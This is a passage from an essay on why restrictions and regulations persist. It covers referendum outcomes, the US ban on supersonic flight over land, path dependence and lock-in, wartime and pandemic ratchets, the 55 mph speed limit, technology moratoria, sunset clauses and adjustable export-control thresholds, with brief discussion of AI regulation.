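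Those figures include the effects of repeat attempts by defeated campaigners. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that places where a local land conservation measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed. Freitas-Groff estimated that without repeat attempts the effect of passing would be closer to 60 points than 40, assuming a win on the fifth attempt lasts as well as a win on the first.

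Policies with large effects on state budgets lasted about as long as policies with small ones. Policies that Freitas-Groff judged important also lasted about as long as those he judged less important, so trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal do not explain the result. The pattern was similar across subjects and for both left-wing and right-wing measures. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and referendums abroad.

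Freitas-Groff explains this persistence by the rise and fall of political interest in a subject. Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, describes a formal model built on this idea in its summary of the work. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and that interest tends to fade. Voters might decide differently ten years later, but they don't get another vote on it. If this explanation is right, policies that keep attracting attention should be less persistent. Measures that directly affected more people, or had more news coverage before the campaign, did persist less, though not dramatically so. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came to favour a policy once it was in force, or that policies built up their own support.

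### What this does to the public-choice account

The finding fits poorly with Coate and Morris's theory that people adapt to a policy and then have more reason to defend it. The proposals that narrowly lost fit it even less well. About 60% of them were still not law a century later, and nobody can have trained, invested or built a business around complying with a law that never passed. Existing firms may have fought some of these proposals each time they came back. But if something as general as fading interest can keep a rejected policy from becoming law for a century, it can probably also keep an adopted one in force, and many cases of persistence can then be explained without a group that has invested in compliance.

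Fading interest is much less of a problem for Olson and Downs, since rational ignorance is itself a kind of inattention. Fading interest and concentrated benefits may therefore work together, and the two explanations predict different outcomes only when attention returns and somebody attempts repeal.

When Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the gap between winning and losing policies grew, because states had often repealed the obsolete ones. Many of the laws in his sample that lasted were presumably still doing something that some people wanted. Deciding which policies are obsolete takes judgement, and "often" is imprecise, but this is evidence against the idea that laws usually outlive their purpose. A law persists in his sense if passing it made a lasting difference, and that can be true of a law that isn't entrenched.

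The study offers little evidence about regulation by agencies. Usually only another vote or a new statute can change a policy set by referendum, whereas an agency can revise its own rule. An agency also employs people to attend to that rule after the public has lost interest, and the firms that must obey it remain interested. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if any version of it was in force, so his data would not show a regulator doubling a requirement or ceasing to enforce it. He also had too few cases of any single type to tell whether pollution rules, for example, differ from the rest. An average over 800 policies could easily hide a few dozen licensing laws that last because licence holders defend them.

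He guesses that federal regulations follow a similar but weaker pattern. When the parties can bargain over how strict a policy should be, as they can with taxes and much of what Congress does, a defeated proposal often comes back in a milder form, so losing the first vote matters less.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Aircraft flying at that speed create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud crack, or sonic boom. The public had reacted angrily to government tests of these booms in the 1960s and 1970s. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace the ban, the aim in 1973 was to prevent booms rather than to limit speed. Researchers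 could not say how much boom was acceptable, so the FAA prohibited all of it. The agency added that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

People living under the likely flight paths gained the most from the ban, but each gained only a little quiet. Its costs fell on a few aircraft makers and airlines. This was the reverse of Olson's usual case, so the ban ought to have been vulnerable.

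Companies that made or flew slower airliners are the most likely hidden beneficiaries of the ban on supersonic flight. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, so when the Anglo-French Concorde entered service in 1976, the ban restricted a foreign aircraft with no American equivalent. But the protection was probably worth little, because Concorde burned a lot of fuel per passenger and only fourteen ever flew for airlines.

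The industry did not defend the ban either when it had the chance. The FAA met eight times with manufacturers and trade associations in August 2025 and reports that they supported moving to a noise-based standard. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that use business aircraft, welcomed a bill to the same effect (NBAA, 2025). Some of these groups may hope to shape the new standard to suit themselves, but that is different from wanting to keep the ban.

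Very few people made a living from the ban either. The FAA estimates that, over the whole period it analysed, its proposal would save companies about $1.57 million in applying for special permission and the agency about $850,000 in processing the applications. That is too little to support a group of compliance workers with a stake in the ban, or to give officials much reason to defend it to protect their jobs.

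Veto points do not explain why the ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted so long, because it was an agency rule and the FAA could have rewritten it without a vote in Congress. The FAA asked for information on supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 for more research, and proposed limits again in 2020 before turning to international negotiations. But these efforts all concerned noise around airports during take-off and landing, and none would have lifted the ban.

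The simplest explanation for why the US ban on supersonic flight over land lasted is that hardly anyone was asking for its repeal. Concorde's owners had their ocean routes, and no company had a new supersonic airliner to sell, partly because of the ban itself. An engineer in 1990 with an idea for a quieter supersonic jet would have had to tell investors that it could not legally fly its most valuable American routes, however quiet it turned out to be. A ban on a product that does not yet exist can last because it prevents the growth of the industry that would lobby against it. When companies already make and sell the product, they can lobby against the ban, at least in its early years.

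The ban therefore seems to have persisted through neglect, and the lack of resistance to repeal fits that reading. In February 2025 Boom Supersonic demonstrated that when an aircraft flies high enough, and only slightly faster than sound, the atmosphere bends the boom away from the ground. President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban that June. In March 2026 the House passed a bill requiring the change. It did so by voice vote, which members use when nobody insists on a recorded count. A Senate committee approved its version in July with support from both parties, according to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic friendly US Senate bill advances to floor debate*.

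The ban on supersonic flight over land is a poorer example of a rule outliving its reasons. Sonic booms are as unpleasant as they were in 1973, and the FAA still regards the original concern as valid. A better way to deal with them has emerged only recently. NASA's research flights showed before Boom's did that a sonic boom can be kept from reaching the ground, but manufacturers say only that it may be possible to do this routinely. For most of its 53 years, the ban was a crude answer to a real problem. A noise limit might have been a better answer much earlier, if only because it would have rewarded people for building quieter aircraft, so neglecting the rule may have kept some designs from being tried.

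Even without organised opposition, lifting the ban on supersonic flight over land has been slow. The president's order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, but the FAA published its proposal seven months late, on 2 July 2026, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The public had until 17 August to comment. The ban still appears to be in force, since the latest known steps are a proposed rule and a bill awaiting a vote in the full Senate. Ordinary procedure can account for a delay of a year or two, so this delay is not evidence of entrenchment.

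The FAA calls its proposal a repeal, but an airline would still need the agency to confirm that its flights keep the pressure of any boom on the ground at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. That limit would exclude the aircraft NASA is testing, which is designed to soften the boom rather than eliminate it. The FAA says more research is needed before it can allow such aircraft, much as it said in 1994.

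## Path dependence and increasing returns

The supersonic ban lasted because hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it. A rule can also last because people have arranged so much around it that replacing it would cost more than it would save, even if nobody earns a rent from the rule. Political scientists call this path dependence, though they often use the term to mean little more than that history matters.

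Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a loose and a strict meaning of path dependence. In the loose sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. In the strict sense, which he takes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, a country that has started down a track finds it very hard to turn back. The economic historian Paul David (2000) gives a mathematical version in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. In his version, a process is path dependent if it cannot "shake free" of its history, so that where it ends up depends on what happened along the way.

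Suppose two similar countries start with different rules for couriers, one requiring a licence and the other requiring insurance. If both have the same rule fifty years later, the process was not path dependent in the strict sense, because the first choice affected only how they reached that rule. If their rules still differ, and nothing about the countries explains the difference, the process was probably path dependent.

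### The urn

The standard illustration is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three. This is a case of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive or more likely.

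After two draws, the chance of having drawn two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same pattern holds however long the drawing goes on:

chance of exactly r reds in n draws = 1 / (n + 1)

Mailler (2023) gives a short proof in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*. Any particular sequence of n draws with r reds has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!, where r! means r × (r − 1) × … × 1. There are n!/(r!(n − r)!) such sequences, so the total probability of drawing r reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever r is. After a thousand draws, 900 reds are therefore as likely as 500 or 20.

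The share of red balls in each urn nevertheless settles, because later draws move it less. The first draw moves it from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth can move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who wanted more red balls would therefore do best to add a few at the start. If the rule were instead to add a ball of the *opposite* colour, the share would always settle at half, whatever the early draws were. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, calls this a balancing process.

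The urn is a rough model of lawmaking. Page points out that only the tally of past draws affects it, not their order, whereas historians usually care a great deal about order. The losing colour also keeps its share of the urn, while a country normally has one courier law or the other. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general version, in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. Suppose one draws three balls and adds a ball of whichever colour is in the majority among the three. If the urn is 60% red, the added ball will be red about 65% of the time. In the long run, nearly every ball in the urn will be the same colour.

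Path dependence is also hard to recognise from observed outcomes alone. Mailler describes a machine that picks a random number between 0 and 1, then adds red balls with that fixed probability. Its draws are statistically identical to those of the Pólya urn, although early draws have no effect on later ones once the number is chosen. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) similarly proves that any record of success that fits a model of lasting merit fits some model of self-reinforcing luck equally well. A law that has survived for a century may have been locked in by early events or popular all along.

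Freitas-Groff avoids this problem by studying close referendums, in which the winning and losing proposals started out about equally popular. His results are about the closest evidence there is of strict path dependence in laws. But he found no sign that policies built up their own support, so increasing returns may not explain the results. Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence.

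### Four sources of increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur developed the theory to explain competition between technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he showed that chance events could lock an economy into a technology that was not necessarily the best. He traced increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations, all of which have counterparts in regulation.

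Suppose a country keeps its ferries safe by having engineers inspect every hull once a year. It spent $50 million on dry docks and a training college, and the inspections cost $5 million a year. Hull sensors would work as well for $3 million a year, but they would also cost $50 million to set up. A country starting from scratch would choose the sensors. The country that already has the dry docks would save $2 million a year by switching, which is worth $40 million today at 5% interest. That is less than the $50 million setup cost, so it is better off keeping the inspections.

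Learning widens inspection's advantage over sensors. After twenty years the inspectors know where each type of hull cracks, so any trial of the sensors will compare a practised system with an unpractised one. Coordination also favours inspection, because insurers, banks and foreign ports all ask for the inspection certificate, and an owner who relied on sensors alone could not borrow money or dock abroad. Expectations entrench the system further. Students train as inspectors because they think it will last, and engineers do not start sensor companies for the same reason, which helps to make the prediction come true.

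These effects protect the inspections much better from replacement by a rival system than from plain repeal. If shipyards began using a material that never cracked, the country could stop inspecting and save $5 million a year without building a new system. Coordination would be the only remaining obstacle, since contracts and foreign ports would still require certificates until someone changed their terms and rules. Path dependence therefore fits Dean Ball's complaint about the FDA's outdated way of testing drugs better than it fits a restriction with no remaining purpose.

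### Why politics may be worse

The economic historian Douglass North extended Arthur's list from technologies to institutions, meaning the laws and customs that people live under. He thought the effect was strongest where many institutions fit together, because people learn whatever skills the whole arrangement rewards, even those of piracy.

Pierson argued that increasing returns are more common and more intense in politics than in markets. People can look for another job if they have a bad employer, but to escape a bad law they have to win a vote or leave the country. People in authority can also rewrite the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage can become a large one. Politics has no equivalent of profit to show what is failing. If ferry accidents rise, the cause might be the inspections, the weather or the crews, and people tend to interpret the figures to suit what they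 already believe.

Politicians' short horizons add to the problem, because a reform usually costs money now and brings benefits after the next election. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Politicians may also make a policy hard to change on purpose, for example by adding veto points, because they expect their opponents to win office eventually.

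These reasons are persuasive, but Pierson offers little measurement to support them. His main figures come from Theda Skocpol's study of large American voluntary associations. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten still had more than about 1% of the population as members a century or more later. But Skocpol was studying associations, not laws, and she included these because they had grown very large.

A government can also use its authority to break path dependence. Pierson concedes in a footnote that the British government switched the country to metric measures when a market might never have done so, since no shop gains by being the first to sell in kilograms. He regards this as a modest exception because switching costs were low, but they are also low for many regulatory changes. For example, a government could require every insurer and port in the country to start accepting sensor readings on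 the same day.

The side effects of a restriction can outlast the restriction itself. Page takes an example from the political scientist Jacob Hacker. During the Second World War the American government limited wages but not benefits, so firms competing for workers offered health insurance instead of higher pay. Unions and workers came to expect it, and insurers built their business around employers. The wage controls ended soon after the war, but most working-age Americans with private insurance still get it through a job.

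### The keyboard and the three degrees

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. In 1985 David argued that typists were stuck with a nineteenth-century layout much worse than the one August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s. Few typists learned Dvorak's layout because few machines had it, so manufacturers had little reason to make more of them.

In *Path Dependence*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1998) report that most claims for the Dvorak keyboard came from August Dvorak's own writings, and that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, supervised the US Navy study often cited in its favour. Other studies found little or no advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis also do not accept the popular story that the Beta video format was better than VHS and lost through bad luck. Beta had a two-year head start, but its early tapes held only an hour, too short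 for a film, and buyers quickly moved to VHS.

Their larger objection was that writers on path dependence had run together claims of very different strength. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees, which the ferries can illustrate:

- **First degree:** an early choice lasts and does no harm. Sensors and inspections are equally good, and the country happens to have inspections.
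- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known. Somebody invented the sensors after the country had built its dry docks.
- **Third degree:** people knew of a better option that was worth its cost, and still did not take it. Sensors would cost only $1 million a year to run, so switching would save $80 million in today's money for an outlay of $50 million, and the country carries on inspecting.

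A claim of harmful lock-in requires third-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is rare in markets because someone could profit by preventing it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first user of technology A gets a benefit of 10, rising by 1 with every ten users, while the first user of technology B gets 4, rising by 3 with every ten. Everyone in turn chooses A, although after 100 users B would have been worth 34 and A only 20. But if somebody owned B, they could pay the first twenty users to choose it. Making up the difference would take about 63 in total, much less than later users would gain.

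This answer is much weaker for laws, because nobody can patent a better ferry code and collect the savings. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that bad arrangements may last a long time where people cannot trade their way out of them. But they cite work by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states' laws for limited liability companies, where uniformity is useful and lock-in might be expected. Those laws became more alike, but the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

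David replied that the third-degree test leaves out too much. If a country has to pay $50 million to correct a mistake, or finds correcting it too expensive, that cost results from the path it took and might have been avoidable at the start. He also thought people patch a bad system whenever it is about to become intolerable, so it seldom gets bad enough to abandon.

If repealing a rule would cost more than it saved from now on, keeping the rule is sensible, even if adopting it was a mistake. If repeal would save more than it cost, switching costs cannot be the whole reason the rule survives. People must also be failing to coordinate, politicians must be looking no further than the next election, or beneficiaries must be protecting their income, as they do in Coate and Morris's model once they have invested in a policy.

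### Change without repeal

If each step along a path makes the next more likely, change is hard to explain. David argues that a system leaves a stable position only when something outside it intervenes. His example is American telephone regulation, which microwave transmission began to undermine in the 1950s by carrying calls without a continuous cable. The break-up of AT&T followed in 1984. Critics object that this account divides history into long periods of stability and occasional shocks, and leaves the shocks unexplained. The political scientist Peter Hall makes a related criticism of rational-choice theories, which he finds better at explaining how institutions work than how they change.

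Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, reply that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. One of their examples is the British House of Lords, which was a hereditary chamber at the centre of politics in the early nineteenth century. Parliament has kept the chamber, but removed its veto over most bills in 1911 and most of its hereditary members in 1999.

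Political scientists in this tradition have named several kinds of gradual change. In *layering*, lawmakers keep an old rule and add new ones beside it, as when New York kept its taxi medallions while cars booked by phone operated under other rules. In *drift*, a rule's text stays the same while circumstances change. A law that required a licence for any AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation would cover more models as chips became cheaper, but fewer dangerous ones as developers learned to build capable models with less computation. In *conversion*, people turn an old rule to a new purpose, as the corn growers did when they began defending an oil-security subsidy as climate policy.

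None of these forms of gradual change requires the majority that repeal would need, so a restriction that nobody can repeal may still lose most of its force, or gain more. Giovanni Capoccia cautions that institutions can also let those who already hold power channel, delay or prevent such change. For instance, the agency that issues the AI licences might have the authority to adjust the threshold whenever drift began to let models escape the licence requirement.

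### Locked into laxity

Increasing returns can favour an unregulated industry as easily as a regulator. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, thinks the greater danger with AI is that they will favour the industry. He argues that policymakers learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But a larger industry also has more political power, and by the time policymakers know which rules are needed, they may be too weak to impose them. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

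Callander adds that the first firms to enter the market are also the first to become active in politics. If a newcomer is about to overtake them with a different kind of AI, they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own. Newcomers who foresee this will stay close to the established approach, and other approaches will go untried. When a technology wins because its makers have more experience, society benefits from that experience, but he argues that lock-in through lobbying is pure waste. The early firms would in this case want a rule rather than no rule, so an industry could escape strict safety law and still entrench a technical standard.

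His chapter is a short theoretical sketch and has no data on what AI firms have lobbied for. He says an industry's political power depends on its numbers, money, public sympathy and spread across electoral districts. The AI industry has money, but less public sympathy, judging by the 40 ballot measures in which voters rejected data centres. In 2026, its largest donors also paid for opposing campaigns.

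Callander would welcome that division, since one of his two remedies is to keep the firms with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular message, so that the industry does not lobby as a bloc. The other is to give an independent agency, preferably a new one, authority over AI before the industry grows too strong. Such an agency would be safer from political pressure because a law to weaken it would have to overcome obstacles such as the Senate filibuster, which in practice takes 60 of 100 votes to end.

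The same 60-vote requirement would protect the agency if the reason for creating it disappeared. Lewis also found that agencies created by statute tend to last longer, so a legislature that followed Callander's advice would make over-regulation harder to undo to reduce the risk of under-regulation. It would also have to choose early, when changing course is easiest and policymakers know least about the danger.

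## Temporary restrictions that stay and those that end

A legislature that has to act before it understands a danger can adopt a restriction for a limited time and hope to revisit it with better information. But the economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how the US government grew in the twentieth century, that government expands in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back.

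### Two kinds of ratchet

In a passage that Lanke (2014) quotes, Higgs divided the process into five stages: precrisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and postcrisis normality. In an Independent Institute article, Higgs insists that the retrenchment is real but incomplete. He compares the size of government after the crisis with the size it would have reached at its old rate of growth, not with its size before the crisis.

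Suppose an index of the government's size stands at 100 and normally grows by 2% a year. A war pushes it up to 160, and five years after the war began it has fallen back to 120. Without the war it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet accounts for only about half of the 20-point rise.

Much of what remains is law rather than spending. Higgs (2009) explains in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that some emergency agencies keep operating, some emergency laws stay in force, and some court decisions become precedents for normal times. He thinks the most important lasting change is in people's ideas about what government may do. Econlib, an online economics library, describes New York City's rent control as a leftover of this kind. It began as a wartime federal measure in 1943. State law now ties it to a housing emergency, defined as a rental vacancy rate of 5% or less, and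 the city's surveys have never found a higher rate.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described a different ratchet in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of inspectors and the businesses they inspect. Their "regulatory ratchet" operates within a single regulatory programme, without a national emergency. Suppose a care home resident dies after a fall, reporters blame the inspectors, and legislators make every home keep a log of floor checks. After the next scandal, which involves medicines, they add a second log. Careful homes now do paperwork designed for careless ones, but evidence that a log is useless doesn't make the news, so legislators face no similar pressure to remove it.

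Higgs expects most emergency measures to end, while Bardach and Kagan expect rules to accumulate. Neither pattern is universal. American airports began making all passengers take off their shoes in 2006, five years after a man tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb, and the government dropped the requirement in 2025. Higgs's claim is harder to refute, because some emergency measure nearly always outlasts a large crisis. Knowing which measures last would be more useful.

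### Emergency rules that ended

The US government ended petrol rationing on 15 August 1945, the day after Japan's surrender, and by the end of the year sugar was the only food it still rationed. Britain kept some food rationing until 1954, partly because food and foreign currency were still scarce.

Most Covid restrictions on daily life ended, although early in the pandemic Econlib saw "grounds for pessimism" that governments would keep part of their new powers. American states that ordered people to stay at home in the spring of 2020 generally began lifting the orders within about two months. England ended its last main domestic restrictions in February 2022, when the virus was still circulating but vaccines had made it much less deadly. These rules heavily burdened nearly everyone every day, and few businesses profited from them. Many also expired unless a governor or minister renewed them.

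A restriction lasted longer when it also served another purpose. In March 2020 American health officials issued an order, known as Title 42, that let border agents expel migrants to prevent the spread of disease. In April 2022 health officials decided it was no longer necessary. States that wanted to keep it as a border control sued, and judges kept it in force until May 2023, about a year after its official rationale had ended.

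The powers used to impose the restrictions often survived too. England's lockdown rules rested mainly on a public health act of 1984, which is still law, so a minister could impose similar rules again. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a study of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. The study found that federal funding of Covid vaccines continued after the emergency. This continued funding fits Higgs's theory of government growth, but it is spending rather than a restriction.

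The pandemic also left some rules looser. In 2020, many states let restaurants sell takeout cocktails, and they later made the permission permanent. Congress repeatedly extended a temporary rule that let Medicare pay for video appointments with patients at home. Once people had used these services, supporters of the looser rules could cite experience as well as predictions.

### The 55 mph speed limit

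In January 1974, during an Arab oil embargo, the U.S. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour by threatening to withhold highway funding from states that allowed more. The stated purpose of the law, the *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974), was to save fuel. The limit was due to end on 30 June 1975, or earlier if the president declared that the fuel shortage no longer required it.

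The embargo ended in March 1974, but no president made the declaration. Congress made the limit permanent six months before it would have expired. The White House's *Enrolled Bill* (1975), a file of advice to President Ford, contains little disagreement about that change. His budget office wanted him to veto the bill because of its highway spending, but listed the permanent limit among its desirable provisions.

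The same bill raised the maximum weight of trucks on interstate highways from 73,280 to 80,000 pounds, to make up for the productivity truckers had lost by driving more slowly. Independent truckers strongly supported the increase, and Ford's advisers warned that a veto might set off a strike. Some of the people with the most to gain from ending the speed limit therefore wanted Ford to sign the bill that kept it.

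By then the limit had a second justification, safety. Road deaths had fallen from 55,511 in 1973 to 46,402 in 1974. The Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), which Congress requested, attributed 3,000 to 5,000 of the 9,100 fewer deaths to slower and more uniform driving. It concluded that safety became the "paramount issue" as the fuel shortage receded. It estimated that in 1983 the limit saved 2,000 to 4,000 lives and a little under 2% of highway fuel, but added a billion hours of driving. This was roughly one extra year of driving for each year of life gained.

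In a poll, 76% of Americans supported the 55 mph limit, but many of them did not obey it. *Speed Limit 55* (1977), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that speeds rose when the public felt the energy crisis had eased. Average speeds on rural interstates were still lower in 1983 than before the law, at 59 mph compared with 65 mph.

Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987, which forty did within two years, and abolished the national limit in 1995. The Cato Institute's *Speed Doesn't Kill* points out that safety groups had predicted 6,400 more deaths, yet the death rate reached a record low in 1997. But cars and roads were getting safer anyway, so the falling death rate does not show that higher speeds were harmless. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Effect of Increased Speed Limits in the Post-NMSL Era* (1998) compared states with their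 own past trends. States that raised their limits had about 350 (9%) more interstate deaths in 1996 than expected, while the others showed no change. A later study, reported by Work Truck, linked about 12,500 deaths over ten years to the repeal.

The limit fits Higgs's account in that an 18-month measure turned into more than twenty years of federal control over something states had previously decided. But it was probably not entrenched. People kept it for a good new reason, based on the accident figures rather than an agency's need for work, and Congress repealed it while that reason still held. The expiry date made little difference because Congress, which had set the date, could remove it beforehand.

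### Moratoria on technology

Governments and scientists have also halted some technologies and promised to reconsider. People who predict that a pause in AI would become indefinite point to the halts that lasted.

| Halt | Who decided | Condition for ending | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Biologists, voluntarily | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists agreed on safeguards in 1975 |
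| US funding of some gain-of-function research, 2014 | The White House | A review and a new policy | Officials resumed funding in 2017 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The American, Soviet and British governments | None agreed | Testing resumed in 1961; a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963 |
| Cloning of human beings, from 1997 | National and state governments | Usually none | The bans remain |
| Germany's oldest reactors, 2011 | The federal government | Three months, for a safety review | Parliament closed them for good |

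In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to match precautions to the risk of each experiment and to use weakened bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory. The federal government issued guidelines in 1976. Officials relaxed them as experience accumulated but never abolished them, so a short halt became a lasting but much lighter restriction.

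Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government halted funding for gain-of-function work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials lifted the halt just over three years later, once they had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, although the research itself had not become safer. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until the government had written a stricter policy.

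The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so it is a poor example of a temporary halt that became permanent. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was a new agreement. By then the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and their weapons designers could continue their work with underground tests. The treaty has no end date, although a member can leave on three months' notice.

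Cloning became a political issue in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and his bioethics commission recommended a law that would expire after three to five years. Congress never passed such a law, but many countries and some American states adopted bans without an end date. Little has happened since to test those bans, because cloning animals still often fails and, as with supersonic flight in the 1990s, hardly anyone is asking for permission to clone people.

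Germany's halt had the clearest condition for ending of the five. Three days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month suspension of a recent law that had extended the lives of German reactors, and the oldest ones shut down. In May the reactor safety commission reported no technical reason to close the plants immediately. By then Merkel's party had lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost sixty years, to a coalition led by the Greens. An ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. At the end of June parliament voted by a large majority to close the oldest reactors permanently and the rest by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short extension during a gas shortage.

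The three-month moratorium after Fukushima gave longtime opponents of nuclear power an opportunity. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel's government had loosened it only a few months before the accident, so the opponents did not need to build a new coalition. The phase-out has also become harder to reverse because the owners have been dismantling the reactors.

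In both halts that ended, the people who could lift the halt were close to those who wanted to resume work. Biologists decided in 1975, and officials who fund biology decided in 2017. They needed only to agree on precautions, which is easier than proving an activity safe. In the cases that lasted, elected politicians faced a public that feared a known harm or objected to the activity itself. Cloning had almost no organised supporters, and armed forces could test nuclear weapons underground instead. German utilities, by contrast, wanted to keep their reactors but failed.

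These explanations are plausible, but five cases are too few to distinguish between them. There are 32 ways to assign a yes-or-no feature to five cases, and two of them perfectly separate the two halts that ended from the three that lasted. A feature assigned by coin tosses would therefore separate them one time in 16. Someone who tried ten such irrelevant features would have about a 48% chance of finding at least one that seemed to explain the difference perfectly.

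The balance between temporary restrictions that stayed and those that ended also depends on which cases are counted. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling and promised to reconsider the pause by 1990, but it is still in force. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s and started again in 2004. A restriction can also last because the reason for it still holds. Nuclear fallout is as harmful as it was in 1963, so the survival of the test ban is not evidence of entrenchment.

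### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It mainly changes what happens when politicians disagree. In the earlier example of veto points, where the House wanted 10, the Senate 40 and the president 65, a rule at 50 stayed in force. If that rule is about to expire, rejecting a bill leaves no rule (0). The House can then offer 10, and the Senate and the president will accept because each prefers 10 to 0, so the expiry date alone weakens the rule from 50 to 10.

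Most sunset reviews end in renewal. Many American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies in the late 1970s, and several later dropped them because the reviews took a lot of work and abolished few agencies. Texas kept its system and has reviewed several hundred agencies since 1977. Its legislature has abolished about forty outright and merged or transferred about fifty more. Reviews there often change how an agency works, but its supporters know the date years ahead and have time to prepare. Legislators may also like having regular occasions to collect contributions from groups that need a renewal.

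Sunset clauses sometimes end national laws. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although its supporters thought the danger was as great as ever. A law with a sunset clause continues only if it still has enough votes, so the clause can end a contested law as easily as an obsolete one.

Legislators can also make temporary provisions permanent. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020, when politicians could not agree on another extension.

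A scheduled review alone is weaker than an expiry date, since the rule continues if nobody acts on the findings. It can still force a question onto the agenda. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and required an independent review within three years. The review recommended allowing scientists to create cloned embryos for research, and parliament narrowly agreed in 2006, while keeping the ban on cloning people. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had both regular reviews and an expiry date. The House of Commons voted to keep the act's temporary powers at every six-monthly review, but most of those still in force expired on schedule after two years.

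### A limit that moves with the technology

An adjustable threshold lets officials relax a restriction without repealing it. The longest record of such adjustments comes from American limits on exporting fast computers, which governments feared could help other countries design weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 a computer needed an export licence if it could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer could perform 6 billion to 12 billion, so a limit fixed at the 1992 level would have covered office computers as well as supercomputers.

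Successive presidents raised the limit instead. For countries such as China and Russia, it reached 28,000 million in 2000, 85,000 million in 2001 and 190,000 million in 2002. The 2002 limit was nearly a thousand times the 1992 figure, which means it doubled about once a year.

Congress found it much harder to remove the system. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they no longer had a meaningful standard, but a 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law's computer provisions. The frequent increases in the limit may have helped the controls survive, since a manufacturer that can get the limit raised has less reason to spend money fighting the law.

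Moving the threshold also required officials to decide whose evidence to trust. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify the latest increase, and IT World Canada reported that the auditors complained the government had relied too heavily on computer industry associations. An adjustable threshold can rise too quickly as well as too slowly, because the companies that usually know most about which machines will soon be common also want to sell more powerful ones.

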